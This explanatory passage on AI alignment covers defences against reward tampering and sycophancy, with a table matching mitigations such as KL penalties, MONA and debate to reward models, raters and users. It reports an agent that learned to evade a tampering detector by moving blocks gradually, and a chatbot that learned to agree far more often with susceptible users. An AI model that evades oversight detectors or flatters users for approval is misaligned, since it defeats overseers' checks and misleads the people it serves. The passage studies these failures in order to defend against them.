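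The same danger exists outside written reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a model. Training then doesn't teach the model to evade the detector, though repeatedly retraining a model until it passes brings back some of the pressure to do so.

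### Which judge each measure protects

Approval can come from a reward model, a paid rater or an end user, and each measure helps more with some of these sources than with others.

| Measure | Where it helps most | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or quantilizer | Any of the three | Errors that the imitator already makes fairly often |
| Agreement penalty | Reward model | Convincing errors, and agreement that the detector misses |
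| Bayesian truth serum | Replaces all three | False beliefs that the model itself holds |
| MONA and decoupled approval | Paid raters and users who interact with the model repeatedly | A single persuasive answer |
| Debate | Paid rater | Disputes with no evidence that the rater can check |
| Reading reasoning without scoring it | Paid rater | Reasons that the model doesn't write down |

Debate can also improve the reward model if the developer trains it on the verdicts that raters reach after hearing both sides. Debate won't improve end-user ratings much, because users are unlikely to follow a debate before rating a response.

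End users are the hardest to protect. In the earlier example, where 2% of users were susceptible, training made the chatbot agree with those users far more often even though its average rate of agreement fell. A single penalty on agreement, set only high enough to keep the average from rising, would be zero in that case. The developer would have to identify the susceptible users and apply a separate penalty for them. It may be simpler to leave users' ratings out of the reward and use their complaints to choose which answers the doctor should review.
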